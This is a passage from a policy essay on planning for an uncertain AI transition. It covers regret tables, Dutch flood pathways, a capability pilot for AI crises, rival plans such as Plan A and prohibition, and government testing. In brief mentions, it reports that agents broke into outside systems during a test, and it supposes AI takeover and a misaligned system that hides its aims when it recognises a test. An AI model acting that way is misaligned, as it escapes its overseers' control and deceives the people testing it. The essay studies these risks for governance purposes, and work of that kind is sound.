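The third step could have exposed the flaw in Britain's influenza plan if the analysts had varied the share of infections without symptoms. Probabilities matter only if the best plan still fails in some futures, because someone must then judge whether those futures are likely enough to worry about.

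Lempert and colleagues count disagreement about what is desirable as part of deep uncertainty, so they score plans by several measures that reflect different people's values. They tried the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for the interest groups. The futures differed in how fast the world economy grew and how far growth could continue without more pollution, among other things. The fixed policies they tested ranged from staying the course to a crash effort, and none was robust. A more flexible policy, called Safety Valve, did better. They then searched for the futures in which it did worst.

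People and computers do different parts of this work. People are good at thinking of new plans, but they are also good at persuading themselves that a favourite plan will succeed. A computer can search thousands of cases for one in which that plan fails.

Mengesha recommends the method for AI because planning from a forecast tends to go wrong in two ways. Either people cannot agree on a forecast and do nothing, or they agree on one and have no plan when events differ from it.

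### An invented example with three futures

One way to compare plans is by regret, which is a plan's loss in a given future minus the best available plan's loss in that future. The numbers in this table are invented. Each cell gives the loss, with the regret in brackets. "Build capacity" means steadily hiring and training people who could respond to a crisis, and "emergency footing" means acting now as if the crisis had begun.

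| Plan | Fast transition | Slow transition | Stalled transition | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (70) | 20 (10) | 0 (0) | 70 |
| Build capacity | 40 (10) | 10 (0) | 5 (5) | 10 |
| Emergency footing | 30 (0) | 30 (20) | 35 (35) | 35 |

In a fast transition the smallest possible loss is 30, so a government that waited would have a regret of 100 − 30 = 70. Building capacity has the smallest maximum regret, 10, although it is the best plan only in a slow transition. Building capacity also has the smallest expected loss for anyone who puts the chance of a fast transition between about 8% and 67%, however they divide the remaining chance between the other two futures.

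Now suppose that training the staff takes ten years and a fast transition arrives in three. The staff would not be ready in time, so the loss from building capacity in the fast case is 95 instead of 40. This raises the largest regret from building capacity to 65, and emergency footing becomes the better plan because its largest regret is 35. The ranking changes once the loss from building capacity in the fast case exceeds 65.

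The planners have avoided having to agree on the chance of a fast transition, but they now have to agree on how much a half-trained staff would help in one, which makes the table itself uncertain. With the new number, the forecast also matters again. Emergency footing gives the smaller expected loss once the chance of a fast transition exceeds a threshold somewhere between 24% and 32%, and informed people's estimates of that chance span a much wider range. Still, a government can find out how long it takes to train inspectors much more easily than it can find out when AGI will arrive.

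Minimizing the maximum regret is also very cautious, because it ignores how likely each future is. In the revised example, it favours emergency footing even if a fast transition has a 5% chance and a slow one 95%. Emergency footing would then have an expected loss of 30, compared with about 14 for building capacity.

The rule's choice can even depend on whether the table includes a plan that nobody wants. If we add a permanent ban on AI to the original table, with a loss of zero in the fast case and 100 in each of the others, its maximum regret is 100, so the rule would never select it. But the ban lowers the smallest possible loss in a fast transition to zero, which raises the maximum regret for building capacity from 10 to 40. Emergency footing stays at 35, so the rule selects it instead. A regret table is therefore more useful for finding out which numbers matter than for making the decision.

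### Adaptive planning in the Dutch delta

About two thirds of the Netherlands is vulnerable to flooding, and nobody knows how high the sea will rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) uses scenarios in which the sea rises by 35 to 85 cm by 2100 and the population either falls from 16 million to 12 million or grows to 24 million. A defence built for the mildest case could fail, while building for the worst could waste a great deal of money. The paper proposes building for the near future and deciding in advance how to switch to other measures.

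Planners choose signposts to monitor, such as the sea level, and set a trigger value for each. Every measure has a tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the plan's goals, and a "sell-by date", when those conditions arrive. A dyke's tipping point might be a particular sea level, and its sell-by date might be 2060 if the sea rises quickly or 2090 if it rises slowly. Haasnoot and colleagues think a rough date is enough, such as 40 to 60 years from now.

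They draw the measures as lines on a map like a subway map. A line ends where the measure stops working, and stations show where planners can change to another line. In their example, the current policy fails after four years and four measures could replace it. Measures A and D work for a century in every scenario. B lasts only about five years, so anyone who chooses it will soon have to pay for another measure. C lasts a century in all scenarios but one, and may be a reasonable choice if planners watch for that scenario and can switch measures in time.

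Haasnoot and colleagues applied this to the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water during droughts. In their simplified analysis, the existing arrangements would be adequate for about 30 years, and improvements would add roughly ten more. After that, the country would have to store more water in the lake or use less, for example by growing crops that tolerate salt or drought.

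The choice of flood defence affects the water supply. The lake drains into the sea by gravity, which becomes harder as the sea rises. The government could raise the lake and its dykes along with the sea, or keep the lake at its present level and install large pumps. The map shows the government, before it buys any pumps, that choosing them would rule out raising the lake to store more water.

The finished plan lists what to do now, what to prepare to keep later options open, and what to monitor. When a trigger goes off, planners may correct the plan, defend it against an outside problem or take advantage of an opportunity. If the assumptions behind the plan have clearly failed, they start again.

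### What the Dutch experience shows about adapting

The Delta Programme works on a fixed timetable. According to its publication *The approach*, a national commissioner reports on progress every year, and the programme is evaluated every six years to see whether it should change course. *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, from the Dutch water authority HHNK, describes the second evaluation, which began in mid-2023. It separates earlier choices that still hold from those that need adjusting, and identifies where the country should prepare alternatives.

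The commissioner, Co Verdaas, presented the results on 7 September 2026. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that he wants spending on water to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%. He also wants the IJsselmeer to hold more water, and preparations to start now for replacing the Maeslant barrier, which protects the Rotterdam area from storm surges. The infrastructure ministry says that carrying on as before "is not an option".

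An adaptive plan is supposed to produce such announcements, preferably while a barrier still works, so this one doesn't necessarily mean the earlier plan failed. Acting on them is harder, even for a rich country with a dedicated commissioner and centuries of practice. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026) covers measures from the programme's first freshwater phase, from 2015 to 2021. Nearly three quarters were late, and those for the main water system were late by three years on average. Late measures almost always cost more than planned.

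Haasnoot and colleagues accept that no short-term result can prove that a planning method works. A fair test would need the same country to follow a rival plan at the same time.

Someone also has to be responsible for monitoring. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* uses the Delta Programme to study who should monitor what, when and for whom. This is a bigger problem for AI than for sea level, which anyone can measure, because AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own progress.

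In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for ministries, courts and regulators. It is meant to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. A public body would monitor what AI can do, including how long it can work unaided, and classify each use by the type of risk and how easily people could reverse an error. Sorting a court's post, for example, would need fewer controls than recommending who goes to prison. The body would also name events that automatically trigger stricter controls, such as more human oversight or suspension. Xavier suggests reviews every three or six months, at least twelve times as often as the Dutch ones. The framework combines existing research, and Xavier has not tested it.

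### A pilot for AI crises

Capability-based planning means looking for abilities that many different crises would require. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tried it on four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentrations of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI.

Mengesha and colleagues wanted to avoid a fault in an American list of emergencies. Of its 15 scenarios, 12 concerned terrorism, and the capabilities that officials derived from the list were also skewed towards terrorism. The researchers therefore chose three either-or questions for each class of threat, which give eight combinations of answers, and collected scenarios for the different combinations. For cyber threats, the questions were whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the AI, and whether it acted without human approval. When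 several scenarios fitted one combination, the researchers chose the most severe.

The team defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use, and listed 65 of them. For each scenario, a rater first decides whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. With 28 scenarios, there are 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario. Each pair needs five judgements, so a single rater would have to make 9,100. The team rated only 13 capabilities, each at most twice.

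A government can then choose a rule for counting the scenarios in which a capability is worth having.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | it changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | it helps at least partly and nothing could replace it |
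| Worst-case | it meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Mobilising public institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that result holds up, a government could begin with these before deciding how much risk to accept. But under the decisive-only rule, institutional mobilisation counted in only about one in 28 scenarios (4%). Containing AI systems already in use ranked first, counting in about nine in 28 (32%).

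The raters thought governments could improvise very little. In the loss-of-control scenarios, a capability was both relevant and impossible to improvise in 62% of cases, compared with 36% for cyber threats, where existing agencies could do more. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that had prepared 11 of the 12 might still fail.

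Mengesha and colleagues say their ranking is tentative. No state has yet had to do most of these things, so the ratings are informed guesses, and another team would have chosen different scenarios. Counting every scenario equally does not make the result neutral, because adding ten cyber scenarios would move cyber capabilities up the list. Their scenarios also fit the Take-Off world in the British government's set better than they fit Slow Burn. The pilot covers the capabilities governments would need, but it does not assess which of them any government has or specify the triggers for investing in one.

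### Futures that nobody listed

Robust decision making, adaptive maps and the capability pilot all depend on a list of futures, and the future that happens may not be on it. Nordström argues that decisions about AI policy involve uncertainty about what is possible, which more facts will not necessarily reduce. For example, if AI let anyone file a competent lawsuit at no cost, the courts could receive so many that they stopped working. This crisis would fit none of the pilot's four classes, because nobody would have attacked anything or lost control of a machine.

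Lempert and colleagues reply that planners can list far more futures than people usually do. If the list is long enough, at least one future on it should resemble the real one closely enough to show whether a plan would survive, even if the details are surprising. They also tested the Safety Valve strategy against a range of futures chosen to be surprising.

Using a computer to test a plan against many possible futures works well when the surprise is an unusual value of a familiar factor, such as AI improving three times as fast as anyone expected. It works less well when the surprise is a new factor. Ten factors with three possible values each produce 59,049 futures, but if none of the ten is the number of lawsuits, testing them all will not reveal a problem in the courts.

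Preparing for effects helps more here than listing causes. Danzig's proposal to test the blood of police officers and firefighters takes this approach. Similarly, a court that can quickly hire temporary judges can use them whether the extra cases come from AI, a financial crash or a new law. Publishing the pilot's either-or questions also helps, because outsiders can see what they leave out and propose others. Both methods reduce how much a government's planners have to imagine, though neither guarantees that the government will be ready.

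### Cheap measures and decisive ones

The no-regret rule ranks measures by the number of scenarios in which they help, so one that helps a little in twenty scenarios ranks above one that would end the crisis in five. The highest-ranked measures may also be the easiest to adopt, since few people object to naming a lead agency or agreeing on whom to call. A government could adopt all of them and end up with a well-run emergency committee that lacks the power to shut anything down.

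The same problem affects robust decision making. A plan might succeed in 950 of 1,000 simulated futures and fail in 50 that are all fast takeoffs. The 95% is a share of the futures that analysts chose to simulate, so it doesn't measure the plan's chance of success.

Planners can rank capabilities by several rules and look closely at any whose rank changes sharply from one rule to another. They could adopt the broadly useful measures and add a few decisive ones as insurance. In the pilot, the existential scenarios alone required four capabilities: containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. These are few enough for a government to consider one by one.

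Decisive powers can also be dangerous. An official who can switch off a country's data centres can use that power against political opponents, and concentration of power is one of the four threats in the same study. Raters can record such side effects, but their scores cannot determine how much risk of abuse to accept for a given amount of protection.

### When there is no time to adapt

Even in the highest of the Dutch scenarios, the sea rises by less than a centimetre a year on average, so a trigger can leave decades for building. AI may leave much less time. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a certain time horizon, and horizons keep doubling every 131 days, as METR measured for the period since 2023. If a government needs 18 months to respond, horizons will double about four times before it finishes, so the trigger must be set at about one eighteenth of the dangerous horizon. If it needs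 three years, which is only the average delay for the main Dutch freshwater measures, the trigger must be set at less than one three-hundredth.

Many people will sincerely doubt that there is any danger at one eighteenth of the dangerous level. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, whereas a trigger set too high lets harm build up unnoticed. Monitoring also needs funding every year, without which a warning system decays into an occasional check. Other fields learned to coordinate their responses over decades of real emergencies. Mengesha argues that AI crises could be too severe, and the time to respond too short, for that kind of learning.

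The best solution is for a government to shorten its response time by doing the slow parts early. It can pass the law, train the staff and rehearse with the cloud companies, so that only the decision has to wait for the trigger. If this cuts the response time from 18 months to two, the government can set the trigger at about 70% of the dangerous level instead of one eighteenth. Officials would then act on much better evidence and with fewer false alarms. Even a government that thinks a fast takeoff unlikely can afford much of this preparation, because it can keep the expensive measures in reserve.

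If takeoff lasts only a few weeks, two months is still too long. The safeguards already running when it starts would have to be enough, and the government would have had to choose them without waiting for a signal. An adaptive plan for AI therefore also needs a fixed part that protects people even if every trigger comes too late.

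## Four rival plans for the whole transition

Four plans address the whole transition to machine intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want societies to become better at withstanding any kind of harm from AI. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse want governments to prepare now for a decade of extremely rapid change. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the campaign group ControlAI wants governments to ban it. Each plan depends on a belief about how AI will develop, and nobody can yet show which belief is right.

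### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if laboratories improve their methods arbitrarily fast, because products would still need testing in real conditions. For example, one hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it partly detected diagnoses doctors had already made. Such mistakes are hard to find before real use, which gives hospitals a good reason to adopt AI slowly.

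Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, because forecasters have no past cases to count and no precise model. They therefore think governments should be very reluctant to restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates. They recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, summarize the policy as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

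The main policy Narayanan and Kapoor oppose is nonproliferation, which uses licences, export controls or bans on downloadable models to limit who can have powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and that training a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper, so the restrictions would have to become harsher every year. Nonproliferation could also make society more fragile. If everyone relied on a few models, a flaw in one could expose all its users, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. To guard against biological weapons, they would rather control dangerous materials and equipment, because that works whether an attacker learned the method from AI or from a website.

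If they are wrong and superintelligence arrives, most of their measures, such as early warning systems and better-protected computer networks, would still do some good. But they acknowledge that a few, including promoting competition and releasing models that anyone can download, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice doesn't work well for downloadable models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

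*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI will remain like earlier technologies. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but for nearly the opposite reason. If AI is unusually dangerous, it is especially important not to slow down the people building defences.

A more specific problem is their claim that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and much less while companies develop it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during a test, before anyone had deployed them. The incident shows that slow adoption by hospitals and banks will not protect them from a system still in the laboratory. One such incident does not refute the whole view, and stronger defences at the companies attacked would have helped no matter who sent the agents.

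### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to produce a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. Their argument is about the total amount of thinking that goes into research:

1. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide.
2. The total mental work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster, because the models improve, become cheaper to run and have more chips to run on.
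3. While AI does little of the research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once its contribution rivals that of humans, the total grows at roughly AI's pace.

Suppose human effort is 100 units and grows 4% a year, while AI effort starts at one unit and grows tenfold a year. The total rises by 13% in the first year and 83% in the second, and in the third it becomes more than five times as large. Anyone watching the total would see little reason for alarm until about a year before the surge.

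The example assumes that a unit of AI effort can replace a unit of human effort, which would be false if AI lacked the judgement to choose good experiments. More effort also doesn't bring proportionally more progress in every field. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and particle physics and drug development much less, because their experiments are slow or expensive.

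Politics would not speed up to match technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would think no faster than before, so the decade would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

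They call the decisions that would arrive in quick succession "grand challenges". These include an AI takeover, new weapons, a small group seizing power with AI's help, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. They accept that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the coming century's problems, so they put much of their effort into improving decision-making in general. For example, they would make it easier for officials to use advanced AI. They would also try to put competent, responsible people in charge before the change begins, though voters and companies may disagree about who those people are.

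MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion this century is more likely than not. They say that if it never comes, much of the preparation will have cost little, like home insurance in a year without a fire. This is true of their suggestion to train officials, but less true of their suggestion to spread data centres and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries, which would be very expensive.

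### Which problems can wait for better AI

Some people who expect superintelligence think most of this preparation is a waste of time. They say the only problem that needs solving now is alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend. They argue that a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over, so no other preparation will matter, whereas people can ask an aligned one to solve everything else.

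MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait for better AI. AI may soon overtake chemists who search for new drugs by hand, and nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough for better AI to help govern it. But they give several reasons why other problems cannot wait.

| Reason to act before superintelligence | Example |
|---|---|
| The problem arrives first | A small group seizes power with moderately capable AI and then controls the more capable AI too |
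| Early rules tend to last | Countries may agree major new rules for space around 2027, and the last such treaty has lasted nearly 60 years |
| The work takes years | Treaties need negotiation, officials need training and politicians serve fixed terms |
| Agreement is possible only while nobody knows who will win | The United States and China promise to share power whichever of them gets there first |

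The last reason depends on attitudes to risk. A guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources and a 20% chance of getting all of them are worth the same on average, but a government that fears ending up with nothing would prefer the guaranteed share. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. An early promise to share therefore helps only if the winner keeps it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such a promise credible would be very challenging.

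This answers the claim that alignment is the only urgent problem, but it is still difficult to decide which other problems can wait. Planners need to know whether a problem will arrive before an AI capable of solving it. They don't need the dates, but people who disagree about how AI will develop may also disagree about which will come first. Where the order is unclear, planners can at least ask how long the human part of the solution takes. For example, a treaty might take six years to negotiate even if an AI could draft it in an afternoon, so negotiations should not wait for that AI.

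Early work can also make AI help available sooner. If procurement rules prevent a ministry from using the best models, the ministry may have no useful advice in the month it most needs help, even if a perfectly aligned system exists.

### Plan A, a delay until 2040

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, fears that preparation will not be enough. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments carry out its Plan A. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) described it as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

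| Year | Events in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence |
| 2030 | AI would have fully automated AI research without the agreement |
| Mid-2030s | AI outperforms top human experts, and countries pause at that level |
| 2040 | Developers build superintelligence |

Kokotajlo explained the agreement in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Companies would improve AI steadily and avoid a sudden explosion in its abilities. They would publish how they train their models and what their research computers are doing, but keep customers' conversations private. This would let companies in other countries catch up, so that no single company or president controlled the only powerful AI. If the agreement collapsed, governments would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could restart the race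 with far more computing power than before.

Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries would check that it did. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The equipment needed for checks might add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. The agreement would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip industry.

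Life in the scenario still changes very fast. By 2032–33 the economy is growing about 85% a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Most people live well on a "citizens' dividend", a payment from the proceeds of AI. A voter who wanted to keep a familiar job would gain little from this kind of slowdown except a better chance that people remain in charge.

Plan A assumes that AI companies will probably build systems smarter than people within one to ten years, and that people will lose control of them if the race continues. It also assumes that the leading company will not be far enough ahead to slow down safely, and would not choose to slow down on its own. If AI instead stops improving soon without help from governments, the inspections will have cost relatively little, but the limits on research could have prevented useful inventions. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, a widely read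 blog, complained in a comment that the plan spends too little time on a future in which AI's self-improvement stalls. The plan adapts better if alignment proves harder than expected, because it allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

### What critics say about Plan A

The politics may be harder than the inspections. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the scenario cannot test a policy while assuming the political change the policy needs. He reports that individual authors gave Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis gave the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. On these figures, the chance that the agreement happens and lasts ten years without serious impairment is about 2–8%. Rodriguez and Cox give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening,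 whether or not it lasts.

The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A is a recommendation, and that only the effects of carrying it out are predictions. Such a conditional forecast can be sound even if the plan is unlikely to be carried out. Friedman's criticism still matters to an official who has to decide where to direct limited political effort.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the idea that outsiders should understand how companies train AI but objects that the agreement has no procedure for making decisions. Even if inspectors established exactly what a Chinese company was doing, for instance, the two governments could still disagree about whether to allow it. One of the plan's writers replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. This writer thinks that openness and the threat to destroy computers would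 be a significant improvement even if governments had to settle everything else case by case. That may be right, but the agreement would be most likely to fail when governments disagreed about a dangerous training run.

The most serious criticism concerns what happens after such a failure. It comes from *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, the institute that also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. Under Plan A, countries hold back software from about 2030 but keep building computers. Forethought expects computing power to grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion that began in 2033 would be about 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and one that began in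 2040 would be about 600 times as fast. One that would have lasted a year in 2030 might last two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040.

Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Plan A answers this with "mutually assured compute destruction", the promise to destroy the new data centres. The destruction would have to be very thorough. If governments destroyed 90% of the computing power added by 2033, there would still be about eleven times as much as in 2030, and on the same estimate the explosion would still be about five times as fast. Governments also could not destroy the research that companies had published in the meantime. The threat may be more valuable for deterring violations of the agreement than for restoring the old situation afterwards.

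Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the first step and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies, then invite China to do the same. He argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. He also suggests smaller measures, such as requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research and development. This version could begin without the agreement that critics doubt most.

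He would put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopted Plan A, and he does not expect anyone to solve the problems in time.

### Amodei's shorter slowdown

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also wants companies to improve AI more slowly, but he asks for much less than Plan A. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He worries that AI has begun to help build its successors, and that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

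First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it followed the safety practices it claimed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help them because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with others, including China. Unlike Plan A, this order allows useful work to begin before any international agreement.

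Amodei also wants to keep China behind by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and better protecting American models from theft. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. It is hard to ask China to join a slowdown while promising American voters that China will stay behind.

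Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi accepts that carelessness can make the risks much worse but doubts that careful work and moderate caution are enough. Zvi also thinks Anthropic's strategy of leading by example encourages others to race towards superintelligence, with safety standards that remain far too low.

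Whether a year or two would be enough depends mostly on what kind of faults advanced AI will have. If testing reveals them, each extra month lets developers find and fix more. Kokotajlo fears that a misaligned system could recognise a test and conceal its aims until it was too powerful to stop. More months of the same testing would then help much less. Amodei hopes to use the time partly for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which might reveal aims that don't show in its behaviour. If researchers cannot make interpretability work in two years, the longer delay in Plan A looks more reasonable.

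### Prohibition

ControlAI founder Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should prohibit superintelligence now and not wait for another warning. By contrast, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether, but can delay it until the world is ready.

A prohibition assumes that superintelligence is too dangerous to build and that governments can stop people from building it. It does not depend on predicting when superintelligence will arrive. But inspectors would be too late if they found a finished superintelligence, so the law would have to forbid some of the steps towards it, such as extremely large training runs or AI that designs its successors with little supervision. Lawmakers would still have to predict which steps are important enough to forbid.

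One argument for prohibition is that it needs fewer things to go right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that compares four ways the future could go and favours "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the means to stop dangerous AI work and then stop it. According to the essay, this path depends on the fewest conditions. However, a plan with fewer conditions can still be less likely to succeed if one of them is very unlikely. For example, a plan that needs three independent things to go right, each with a 60% chance, succeeds about 22% of the time, which is better than a plan that needs only one thing with a 5% chance.

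Enforcement is the main difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years. Inspectors who could find a project using 100,000 chips might easily miss one using 400. This is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect such restrictions to become steadily harsher.

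Supporters can reply that a ban would also slow the research that makes training cheaper. Advanced chips also depend on specialised machines that few companies can make, so governments could limit the supply of chips as well as their use. But if everyone else stopped making progress, even a small secret project could eventually overtake them. Plan A is less vulnerable to this because the public projects keep improving, and a secret one would struggle to keep up.

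Banning superintelligence would do little harm if it turned out to be impossible, provided the law did not also block ordinary AI. But if people could have built it safely, a ban might do enormous harm. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. But a ban would not have to prevent all of this progress. Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at its present abilities would change society over 20 years as much as the internet did.

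### Where the plans agree

People who disagree about superintelligence recommend some of the same policies. Narayanan and Kapoor, MacAskill and Moorhouse, and Kokotajlo all want governments to employ more people who understand AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also want legal protection for whistleblowers and more openness from companies, because these reduce uncertainty. Kokotajlo wants the same two measures because they make a secret race harder. A government enforcing a prohibition would need both measures too.

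More surprisingly, Narayanan, Kapoor and Kokotajlo all support spreading AI widely. Narayanan and Kapoor want it to spread faster because they think obstacles to adoption will delay its benefits. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence within years, wants the public to have nearly the same AI as the companies that build it, so that no small group has an overwhelming advantage. He would prefer AI companies to automate everyone else's work before their own, because automating their own first speeds up the race.

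The plans agree only in part even on access to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would let competing companies release models for anyone to download, whereas Kokotajlo wants AI to spread under limits that every government can check. A law that only promoted "access to AI" would satisfy both sides at first, but they would disagree once a company wanted to release something dangerous.

### Where one plan damages another

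| Step | Plan it could help | Plan it could damage |
|---|---|---|
| Release very capable models for anyone to download | Resilience, by letting defenders and researchers use them | Prohibition, because nobody can recall them |
| Publish how companies train AI | Plan A, by making secret races harder | Amodei's slowdown, by helping Chinese companies catch up |
| Build many more data centres during a pause | Plan A, by providing computing power for safety research | Early preparation, by leaving less time if the pause collapses |
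| Improve AI algorithms faster now | Early preparation, by spreading the change over more years | Plan A and prohibition, by bringing dangerous AI closer |

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to slow the most rapid phase of change, and one of their suggestions is to start it earlier. If researchers make the easy software improvements now, fewer will remain when AI takes over the research, and a shortage of computing power will limit the intelligence explosion sooner. They also suggest regulation, or a strong lead for the United States and its allies that would give them time to be careful. Plan A, by contrast, tries to slow software progress while computing power accumulates. Both aim for a slower explosion, but a government that tried both could end up accelerating software in the 2020s and then trying to restrain it in the 2030s.

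Where the plans conflict and the evidence is weak, Collingridge's advice supports choosing the step that a government can reverse. A government can quickly lift a limit on training runs, but it cannot unpublish a training method. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since patients may die waiting for a cure, and a country that falls behind a secret rival may not be able to catch up.

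## Preparations that can begin now

A government can start work before choosing among the four plans. Under any of them, it would need to test AI systems, hear quickly about accidents and support people who lose their jobs. But these measures respond to different kinds of evidence, and most take too long to set up during a crisis.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Sarma and colleagues would introduce security measures according to what AI systems can do, and economic measures in response to observed effects such as layoffs, falling wages or a jump in productivity. For security, officials therefore have to test models before release, and should plan for capabilities to arrive at the early end of the plausible range of dates. They should support research and training steadily whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting long programmes is expensive.

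This rule covers when to use a measure, but the government has to prepare the measure much earlier. Larger unemployment benefits, retraining places and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years to legislate and put in place. If a scheme takes three years to set up and the layoffs last two, a government that starts work when the layoffs begin will pay its first claim a year after they end.

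The advice on economic measures also assumes that disruption takes years. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI automated much of office work within months, retraining might fail because there would be no comparable jobs to train for. Paying people an income would then matter far more than retraining them.

The building times in this table are rough.

| Measure | Time to build | What sets it in motion | Who runs it | Position in December 2026 |
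|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of AI | About a year to begin | A new model, before release | A public institute | Exists in Britain and the United States |
| Incident reporting | Months if voluntary, one to two years by state law | An accident or near-miss | State or federal agencies | Partly in place |
| Power to withdraw a model | More than five years in the EU | A serious risk from a model | The European Commission | In force in the EU |
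| Automatic income support | Years | Labour-market figures | Labour ministries or states | Older, limited schemes only |
| Taxes and funds less tied to wages | Years | Nothing, since they run continuously | Finance ministries | Mostly proposals |
| Central bank scenarios | Months | Inflation and employment figures | The Federal Reserve | Begun |

### Testing AI inside government

Government testers look for dangerous abilities in AI models and check companies' claims about them. Horowitz argues in Axios' *AI+ Government* that the leading companies have good reasons to raise alarms but also profit from advertising what their models can do, so the government needs to be able to judge for itself.

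Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and by 2024 the institute was piloting secure ways to test models before release. The American equivalent is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Sarma and colleagues think such bodies lack the resources to keep pace with AI companies and need permanent funding instead of one-off grants. A White House memorandum set an October 2026 deadline for a programme in which AI companies and security agencies would share intelligence about threats and jointly attack AI systems to find weaknesses. Responsibility for AI security is spread across many US agencies, and Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* predicts that the division of work will keep changing.

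Testing also has to be frequent. If time horizons double every 131 days, a model tested a year after the last one could handle tasks about seven times as long. With monthly tests, task length would grow by only about 17% between tests. Sarma and colleagues likewise consider annual assessments too slow if the decisive capabilities appear in the late 2020s.

### Incident reports, audits and the power to withdraw a model

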